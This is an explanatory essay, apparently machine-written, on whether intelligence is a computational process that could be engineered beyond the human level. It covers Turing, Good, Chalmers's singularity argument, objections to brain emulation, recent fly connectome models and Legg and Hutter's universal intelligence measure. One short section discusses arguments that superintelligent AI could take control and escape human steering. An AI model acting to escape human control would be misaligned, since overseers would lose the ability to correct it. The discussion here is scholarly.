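# Is intelligence a general computational process that could be engineered beyond the human level?

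## What does it mean to call intelligence a general computational process?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), many researchers and philosophers hold that intelligence is a general computational process. They think a mind works by carrying out steps that another system could also carry out. The resulting ability applies to many kinds of problems and does not depend on human brains, just as arithmetic does not depend on fingers. People who hold this view usually also expect that engineers could build machines with the same ability, and that those machines could surpass the human level. Each of these ideas rests on different evidence, and a person can consistently accept some and reject others.

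### Computation, algorithm and substrate

A clerk can put a stack of invoices in order by number without knowing what invoices are for. The clerk lays them out in a row, compares the two leftmost, and swaps them if the left one has the higher number. Whether or not there was a swap, the clerk then moves one place to the right and does the same again, until the end of the row. The clerk repeats the whole pass from the left until a pass produces no swaps. With invoices 7, 3 and 5, the first pass turns the row into 3, 7, 5 and then into 3, 5, 7. The second pass produces no swaps, so the job ends after four comparisons and two swaps.

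A procedure of this kind is an algorithm, a finite set of exact steps that turns inputs into outputs. Carrying out an algorithm is computation. A computer chip can also carry out the clerk's algorithm. It holds the three numbers as patterns of electric charge instead of ink, and reaches the same result after the same four comparisons and two swaps. The physical material that carries out a process is its substrate, which is paper and a human body for the clerk and silicon for the chip. Changing the substrate affects the speed, energy use and chance of error, but not which steps occur or what they produce.

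In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained digital computers by comparing them to a "human computer", a person who calculates by following a book of fixed rules and has an unlimited supply of paper. The machine has a store in place of the paper and the rule book, an executive unit that performs the individual operations, and a control that makes sure the instructions are followed in the right order. Turing pointed out that Charles Babbage had planned such a machine in the nineteenth century, using wheels and cards and no electricity. He concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers is only a superficial similarity.

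Turing also stressed that digital computers are universal. Given enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, one digital computer can mimic any machine that moves in jumps between definite states. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that developers have the full code of a present-day AI system, so the system can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer, and developers can copy its memory exactly.

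None of this yet shows that thinking is like sorting. Everyone agrees that invoices are sorted when they are in the right order, but people disagree about what would count as a complete account of thought. Universality also doesn't make a computer generally intelligent, since a machine that can run any program can also run a useless one. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubted that Turing would have extended universality from computation to intelligence, a word that hardly appears in the 1950 paper after its title.

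### Four claims in one

General intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of different tasks, including new ones. A pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic and does not have it. With that term in place, the view described at the start breaks down into four claims:

1. The mechanism claim: intelligent behaviour arises from a mechanism that a machine could carry out.
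2. The generality claim: the ability is general, and one can describe it without reference to humans.
3. The engineering claim: engineers can produce it.
4. The headroom claim: humans are not its upper limit.

Turing argued that a machine with fixed rules could still be general because it could learn. Its basic rules of operation would stay the same, but they would direct it to revise other, more temporary rules in its memory, an arrangement he compared to the Constitution of the United States. Such a machine could acquire abilities that its builders never explicitly programmed.

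Someone can accept the mechanism claim but deny the generality claim. The psychologist Howard Gardner argued that humans have a set of specific intellectual aptitudes rather than an all-purpose faculty. A follower of Gardner could grant that each aptitude is a mechanism, but would expect engineers to have to solve many separate problems rather than find a single process.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take a position in between. They call a system generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. This definition doesn't mention humans, and they are willing to apply it to apes and machines. But they reject the further idea that all intelligent systems can be ranked on a single scale with a human level marked on it. Any overall score depends on how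 much weight is given to vision relative to, say, verbal puzzles, and other weights would be about as plausible. If they are right, the headroom claim needs rewording, because "above the human level" would have to mean better at a particular list of tasks, and the choice of list would always be open to argument.

The generality claim does not imply the engineering claim. A person might believe that the brain is a general mechanism and still doubt that anyone will ever build its equal. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lists some grounds for this doubt, including that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck or an enormously complex history that people could never reproduce. The word "can" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that something is possible or that people know how to do it. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*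 (1976), the computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accepted that human-level machine intelligence was possible but denied that anyone yet knew how to achieve it. He wrote that the computers of the day could reach that level if somebody programmed them well enough, but he saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would be sufficient even with a billion times the processing power.

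Finally, one can accept that intelligence could be engineered but deny that it could be taken beyond the human level. Chalmers considers the objections that humans are already at the limit of possible intelligence, that they are at a local peak with no easy path upward, or that their ability to make minds happens to stop at exactly the human level. He finds these implausible but does not rule them out. He also concedes that copying a human brain in detail could produce human-level AI but would not by itself lead further, since a more faithful copy would be no more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together, although they insist that physics and mathematics set limits somewhere.

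### Judging intelligence by behaviour

Debate about these claims easily turns into a dispute about whether a machine could really think. Turing considered that question too meaningless to deserve discussion. He proposed asking instead whether a digital computer could do well at what he called the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to work out which is which. Geoffrey Jefferson had insisted in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, if this standard were taken to its extreme, nobody could say that other people think. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he saw no need to solve the mystery before answering his own question.

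Chalmers reaches the same view by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is wholly a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. He does this because machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The stipulation also lets him set aside the objection, made by philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block, that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. In this behavioural sense, an engineered mind is any artificial system that behaves intelligently, conscious or not.

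Measuring intelligence by competence leaves out whatever else matters about a mind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) wondered whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle a highly intelligent one when it became obsolete. We cannot answer either question by measuring competence.

The behavioural reading also leaves out how a system arrives at its outputs, a more contentious omission. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that some existing AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Part of their case was that people infer one another's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without ever looking inside one another's heads. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the discussion at Daily Nous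 that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible typed input, could in principle pass any test by keyboard, yet no one would call it intelligent. The table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin regards its size as irrelevant to the conceptual point. He added that when people credit a stranger with intelligence, they rely on knowing that the stranger has a normal human brain, background knowledge they lack in the case of a computer.

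Maudlin's argument about the word "intelligent" does not undermine Chalmers's reason for looking at behaviour, because a table with superintelligent answers would change the world as much as any other source of them. The argument about inference is harder to dismiss. We can infer much more about a human's other abilities from a short conversation than we can about a machine's, because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests. Language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots, can score above the human average on these tests, but this does not show that they have a human's range of abilities. Behavioural evidence of general intelligence therefore has to come from many different tasks, preferably including some that the builders did not prepare for.

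### From Turing to Chalmers

Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would identify it correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he spent most of the paper answering objections. He suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection, and hoped it would go faster because an experimenter can choose which changes to try. Turing used evolution as a model for the procedure, but not yet as proof that the procedure would work. In a 1951 passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he wrote that thinking machines,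 once built, would soon outstrip human powers and eventually take control.

Good gave the headroom claim its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build a machine with human intelligence could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he gave no calculation to support the figure.

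In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Hans Moravec, then at Stanford University, used evolution as evidence that intelligence could be engineered. He pointed to octopuses and other animals whose intelligence had evolved separately from that of mammals. These cases, he wrote, should give "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. McCarthy's sceptical note responded to this essay. Moravec sounded more cautious about progress in a later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), conceding that human performance in most areas seemed as elusive as ever.

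Chalmers turned this material into an explicit argument with three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least equal to human intelligence, and he supports it with arguments from brain emulation and from evolution. The extension premise is that people will soon improve such a system past the human level, because most methods of building AI leave room for improvement. The amplification premise, which comes from Good, is that systems above the human level will produce others far above it. All three are predictions, so they go beyond the engineering and headroom claims, which concern only what is possible. Chalmers qualifies them with the phrase "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention. He also acknowledges that his labels make sense only if intelligence can be compared between systems, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel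 dispute.

The labels AI, AI+ and AI++ are still useful for distinguishing thresholds. The table lists them beside Good's term and the two that Genewein and colleagues use, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Label | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human | Chalmers |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human | Chalmers |
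| AI++ | At least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse | Chalmers |
| Ultraintelligent machine | Far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities | Good |
| AGI | Roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks | Genewein and colleagues |
| ASI | Exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks | Genewein and colleagues |

"Human-level AI" and "superintelligence" are plainer terms for most of these ideas. Human-level AI matches humans in nearly all cognitive tasks of interest. Superintelligence is far more capable than the best humans in nearly all of them, which makes it similar to AI++ and Good's machine. ASI is a higher standard because a system must outperform whole organisations of experts, not only the best individuals.

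### The link to catastrophic risk

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves out the proviso when he quotes the sentence, but arguments about catastrophic risk depend on whether it holds. In *The Compendium*, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue that an AI able to do everything a human can do on a computer could also do AI research, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that humanity would be powerless to control it. The four claims supply only one premise of that argument, that such systems are possible. The argument also requires that someone builds them, that their goals conflict with human survival, and that attempts to steer or stop them fail. One reader of the paper's announcement disputed the premise about control, arguing that a small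 person in the cockpit can control an enormous truck and that it is not obvious that a powerful AI would lack a cockpit.

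## Could a machine do what the brain does?

Human brains produce intelligent behaviour. If a brain does this as a mechanism, engineers might build something that works the same way, or simulate a brain on a computer. This is the most direct argument for the mechanism claim. Chalmers prefers it to the argument from evolution, which he doubts more.

### The emulation argument

The argument has three premises:

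1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

"AI" again means a system of at least human level, and "before long" means within centuries. Chalmers uses "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to be a machine, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. A critic could answer that something nonphysical intervenes in the brain and changes what people do. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he finds little evidence that anything nonphysical intervenes in this way. He adds that even if it did, engineers might be able to emulate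 its effects, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

The third premise is close to true by definition, since Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. Most of the dispute therefore concerns the second premise. Chalmers supports it partly by citing the steady progress of biology and computing, and partly by arguing that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, so they can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts.

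### Simulating a process and being a computation

That principle is a version of the physical Church-Turing thesis. The original thesis, which dates from work by Turing and the logician Alonzo Church in 1936, holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can calculate anything a clerk could by following fixed rules. The physical thesis, which the physicist David Deutsch stated in an influential form in 1985, extends the idea to nature. The version relevant here holds that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy.

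Nobody has proved the physical thesis, and mathematics alone could not prove it, because it is a conjecture about the laws of nature. A single physical process that no computer could approximate would refute it, but physicists have not found one. The thesis also does not limit how long a simulation may take, so it does not answer arguments about feasibility, such as a claimed proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable.

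If the physical thesis is true, a computer could simulate the brain, but it does not follow that the brain is a computer or that thinking is a computation. A computer can also simulate a thunderstorm, and few people would say that a thunderstorm calculates anything. Simulation is still enough for the emulation argument, because proofs, plans and sentences are just as useful when a simulation produces them. A simulated storm produces no real rain, but a simulated accountant who adds up a column of figures produces the real total.

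Anyone who claims that intelligence *is* a computational process needs the stronger statement. One way to defend it is to define computation more broadly. Rapaport (2023) notes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has a more general notion of computation, on which the brain computes even though it does not work like a Turing machine. This makes the stronger statement easier to accept, but less informative about whether an ordinary computer could do what the brain does.

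### Gödel's theorem and hypercomputers

The best-known attempt to show that no computer could match the mind starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains a true statement it cannot prove. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that this result separates people from machines. A machine that proves theorems by fixed rules corresponds to some formal system. Lucas claimed that a human mathematician can construct the unprovable statement for that system and see that it is true, and so can do something the machine cannot.

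The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified the weak point in this reasoning. The mathematician can prove that the statement is true if the system is consistent, but nobody could be sure that a system complicated enough to describe a human brain is consistent. The machine can prove the same conditional statement. Turing had also observed in 1950 that people assert without proof that the human intellect has no such limits.

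The physicist Roger Penrose developed the Gödelian argument into the hypothesis that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Standard quantum mechanics would not be enough for this, since an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, although often extremely slowly. Penrose therefore relies on physics that nobody has yet discovered. Chalmers thinks the Gödelian arguments fail, but his reply to Penrose does not depend on their failing. He points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so if it runs on special quantum processes, engineers could in principle build an artificial system that uses them too.

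Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection in a journal symposium on Chalmers's article. Computer scientists can classify machines by the problems they can solve. No Turing machine, for example, can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. A hypothetical machine that could do this would be a hypercomputer, which belongs to a higher class. Bringsjord holds that humans are in the higher class and that AI can never leave the Turing class, so it will never reach human level. He also argues that a Turing-class machine cannot create a hypercomputer, and concludes that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++.

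Chalmers replies that computational class is a poor measure of intelligence. Mice, apes and Einstein could all belong to the Turing class, and nothing suggests that humans are near its upper end. The theorem about what Turing machines can create applies only to a machine limited to its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. An AI that could manipulate noncomputable processes in nature might build a hypercomputer from them. He also sees little reason to think that humans belong to the higher class. If they do, some natural process must be responsible, and engineers might use it too.

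### If the brain's process is not computable

Chalmers gives much the same answer to several critics: whatever process the brain uses, people could build a machine that uses it too. He says his argument does not require AI to be computational. This is a coherent defence of the claim that engineers could produce intelligence, but it gives up the claim that intelligence is a computational process, which matters more than it may seem.

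If thinking depended on an exotic physical process, it would matter what a thinking machine was made of. Ordinary programs can be copied exactly and moved between machines, but a device built around Penrose's hypothetical physics might not allow either. Quantum theory already rules out exact copying of an unknown quantum state. Engineers would also have to find the process and learn to control it, so experience with digital computers would be a poor guide to the difficulty. The mechanism claim and the engineering claim could both still be true, but arguments that rely on easy copying or faster chips would need new support.

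This difficulty arises only if some objection to computability succeeds, and the Gödelian ones do not. Answering the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus requires almost no concession. Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human skill does not consist in applying explicit rules to symbols and that no computational machine could emulate it. Chalmers points out that the brain might instead rely on "subsymbolic" processes, such as those in networks of simple connected units. Such a network contains no rule like "if the opponent castles early, attack on the king's side", but each unit just adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number, which any digital computer can do. Dreyfus's criticism is therefore effective against the theory that thought applies explicit rules to symbols, but it does not rule out that thought follows some other algorithm.

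### Behaviour without understanding

The objection that behaviour is not enough for a mind rests largely on thought experiments. In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sits in a room, and answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them. Searle applied the same reasoning to brain emulation by imagining that the person instead operates water pipes and valves arranged to match the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. He concluded that there is still no understanding in either the person or the pipes. In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that works much like Maudlin's look-up table.

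A brain emulation would resemble Searle's pipes, which have the inner workings of a brain, rather than Block's machine, which has the right outputs but works nothing like a brain. Chalmers holds that a system which duplicates a brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs will also duplicate consciousness and understanding. Searle disagrees, but their disagreement does not affect the behavioural version of the mechanism claim, because Searle grants from the start that the answers are perfect.

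According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the symposium, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argues that the brain is non-computational, and that replacing neurons one by one with artificial parts is conceptually plausible but in reality meaningless. She also considers consciousness crucial for understanding and wisdom. Chalmers replies that one can equate intelligence with understanding and make the same argument, concluding that an emulation would produce AI with human-level understanding. This reply works if understanding is something that brains do and that shows in behaviour, but it would not persuade someone who agrees with Searle that an emulation would lack understanding.

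### Is the brain too complex to model?

Arkady Plotnitsky, a philosopher and cultural theorist, disputes the second premise directly. In Awret's summary, he denies that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers responds with a timetable. He expects good simulations of individual cells, their connections and the way these change by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these are "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They show how loosely he uses the phrase "before long", and they would not reassure anyone who doubts that such simulation is possible even in principle.

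Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith develop the objection from complexity in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. As Rapaport summarises their argument, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. That requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and they argue that nobody can build one because the brain is a complex system. This is partly because the next event in such a system may depend on a long history, not only on the last step or two, and partly because averages over past behaviour lose information, so no sample of data is representative enough to train on.

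Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith's book does not prove its conclusion. They argue that complex systems do not fit any *known* type of mathematical model, but to prove that such systems cannot be modelled, they would have to rule out unknown types too. He also rejects their requirement of accurate prediction. People drive cars without predicting traffic exactly, so a machine could drive as well as they do without exact predictions. He adds that AI does not have to copy a brain. There is no generic brain to copy, only particular people's brains, and an artificial system only has to get within the range of human cognition.

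Weather models show how strict the requirement of prediction is. Forecasters cannot say where a storm will be in two months, but their models still generate realistic storms. Similarly, a model that could not predict a particular person's next remark might still make sensible remarks. Landgrebe and Smith also claimed that no adequate training material exists for language, and that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for artificial general intelligence. Language models trained on large collections of text now hold fluent conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith could argue that this falls short of mastery, but their claim about training material looks much weaker than it did.

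### Do organisms differ in kind from algorithms?

A more recent objection comes from theoretical biology. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that general intelligence depends on finding new affordances, meaning opportunities or obstacles that the surroundings present to an agent with goals. An engine block is part of a car, but someone could also use it as a paperweight or crack coconuts on its corners. They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance or deduce a new use from the old ones. On their account, an algorithm can work only with possibilities that its designers have defined beforehand. They conclude, without appealing to immaterial minds or exotic physics, that true artificial general intelligence is out of reach within the current algorithmic approach.

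Jaeger and a different group of colleagues broadened the case in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). Before anyone can apply a rule, they argue, someone must decide which features of a situation matter. Programmers do this for an algorithm when they specify its inputs and goal, but organisms, from bacteria to humans, must do it for themselves. Organisms can do this because they continually produce and repair their own parts, so some things are good or bad for them. Jaeger and colleagues hold that no formal system can fully capture this ability, because a rule for picking out what is relevant would apply only to features already picked out. The rule for choosing those features would face the same problem.

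An algorithm may still be able to find uses for an object even if nobody can list them all. A short set of grammatical rules can generate endlessly many sentences that nobody has listed. Likewise, a program with general knowledge of weight, shape and hardness could work out that an engine block will crack a coconut. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) asked people and chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, though the best human ideas matched or beat them. This is a weak test of the biological claim, because people have written a great deal about ropes and boxes, and the experimenters set the task. But it counts against the idea that an algorithm can only choose from a list of uses its designers supplied.

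The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had made an earlier argument about self-production. He claimed that organisms are circular in a way no computer could simulate, because every process that makes a part of the organism is itself a product of the organism. Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart (2009) answered by expressing such a circular organisation in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Circularity alone is therefore no barrier to computation, though they left open that a richer definition of life might include something that is.

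If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, a detailed enough simulation of an animal and its surroundings would include the animal's discovery of new affordances, even if no programmer had defined what an affordance is. A defender of the biological view who thinks organisms are purely physical must therefore either deny the thesis, which would require some evidence from physics, or say that a simulated organism only appears to find things relevant. The second reply returns to Searle's dispute and doesn't challenge the claim that the simulated organism would behave like the real one. The biological view still suggests a plausible engineering hypothesis, that systems that have to keep themselves going may cope better with unfamiliar situations than systems that solve problems set by others. Builders could respond by making artificial systems more like organisms.

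### Does intelligence need a body?

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, objected in the symposium that a brain does more than process symbols and is inseparable from its immediate environment. According to Awret, he also claimed that nobody could simulate senses refined by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Chalmers replies that if intelligence needs a body, engineers can put the AI in a robot, or simulate the body and its surroundings along with the brain. He gives the same answer to the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, who stressed culture.

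Recent biology suggests that the body plays a substantial part in controlling behaviour. A map of the fruit fly's nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body, which earlier maps left out. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter reports in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* that the map shows many local circuits that together coordinate behaviour. An emulation of the brain alone would miss these circuits. Including them makes the task larger, but there is no reason here to think that a computer could simulate the circuits in the brain and not those in the rest of the body.

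### How far brain emulation has come

All these replies concern what is possible in principle. The best survey of what people can do in practice is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), which defines emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. In the report, a model that only matches a system's outputs is a simulation. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

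Emulation in this sense needs a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections (synapses) between them. It also needs recordings of the neurons' activity, because the map alone leaves many properties of the neurons unknown. The table gives the position Zanichelli and colleagues described in 2025.

| Animal | Connectome | Neurons recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode *C. elegans* | Complete, from about ten individuals | About half |
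| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About one million, or 1 per cent of the brain |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small local samples |

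The nematode, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Forty years later, no one has emulated it. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling, but signals in its model run only from the neurons to the body. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm also sends signals from the body back to the neurons, and it reproduces a realistic zigzag movement. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that BAAIWorm covers only 136 of the 302 neurons. The main thing missing is data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often failed to follow the mapped connections, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside the synapses.

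Researchers have gone further with the fruit fly, which has a much larger brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons. Every neuron followed the same simple rules. It added up its inputs, slowly lost charge, and fired when it reached a threshold. They took the connection strengths from the connectome and multiplied them all by one adjustable number. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with randomly shuffled connection strengths.

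Shiu and colleagues also tested the model's predictions in live flies, using light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, and only four did. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines a useful part of what a brain does. But every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so the model cannot represent a cell that works by quieting another cell's ongoing activity. It also leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and at least one of the mispredicted cell types seems to depend on them.

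In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body with 87 joints. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean its antennae when simulated dust collects on them, and then eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) reports that much of this behaviour does not come from the connectome. The team chose the links between brain and body by hand, using a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking. The simulated visual system has little effect on behaviour, and hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing.

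Eon had nevertheless announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In response, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a simulated fly's body to a model of the worm's 302 neurons. They fed signals from the body into the model at random, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor activity into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly. Brunton and colleagues conclude that lifelike behaviour does not prove that a brain model is faithful, because all the learning had taken place in the translating network. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suspected almost any random network might have made Eon's fly walk. Philip Shiu, who works at Eon and led the 2024 study, conceded that the virtual fly was not a "full blown copy". The earlier feeding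 result is better supported, because shuffled wiring failed to reproduce it.

A new map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord led to another wave of demonstrations in September 2026. The map, presented in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), covers more than 166,000 neurons. *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (Tom's Hardware) reports that programmers soon had it playing the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the code behind such demonstrations and found that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some train a flexible program on top of the connectome, which makes the connectome itself "beside the point". The map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or each cell's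 electrical properties.

Computing power is not the main obstacle at this scale. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and that large clusters have run networks of heavily simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain. Mapping a neuron has also become cheaper, falling from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Recording from living brains is harder to scale up, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn how structure determines function in small animals, and use that knowledge to infer how larger brains work from their maps.

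In November 2026, Stanford announced a plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model trained on data to be collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about the project's feasibility and usefulness. Even if the project succeeds, a model fitted to recordings could match a brain's activity without reproducing the causes of that activity, in which case it would not be an emulation in the strict sense. The fly results make Chalmers's second premise more credible than when he stated it in 2010. But his timescale was centuries, and the difficulty of emulating even the worm's 302 neurons suggests that he was right not to predict emulation within decades.

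## Can intelligence be defined without taking humans as the standard?

Even if thinking is computation, we still need to know which computations are intelligent. Stephen Wolfram argues in *Intelligence in the Universe* that a vast range of systems, including some with very simple rules, perform equally sophisticated computations. He calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence. If it is right, the moving air in a storm might compute as elaborately as a human brain. Wolfram points out that if intelligence were just the ability to do sophisticated computation, it would not need billions of years of evolution, and we should see it all over the universe.

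The principle is a conjecture, but the difficulty would remain even if it were false. The clerk's sorting procedure is also a computation, and nobody considers it a mind, so a definition of intelligence has to include some computations and exclude others. The easiest way is to count whatever resembles human thought, but this would give up half of the generality claim, that one can describe the ability without reference to humans. The main alternative is to define intelligence by success in reaching goals.

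### Scoring an agent in every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a definition that doesn't take humans as the standard in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed existing definitions and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then expressed mathematically.

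An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment has its own rule for what earns reward, so almost any task can be described this way. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

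The score of an agent is a weighted sum of its results in all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. It can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
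- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every additional bit of complexity.
- Υ, the Greek capital letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

K is known as Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits have high complexity, because almost no such string has a description much shorter than itself.

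There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that reason like the person who says 10 to score well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

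The measure gives sensible results in clear cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, earns a high reward in the chess environment and very little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a crude program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. A storm would also score badly, however much it computes. If someone treated its air pressure as a series of actions, those actions would be unrelated to the rewards, so the storm would probably score about as well as an agent that acts at random.

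### How the score depends on the programming language

The formula does not refer to humans, but using it requires choosing a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. The length of the shortest program depends on this choice, much as a task that takes a page of code in one programming language may take a single built-in command in another.

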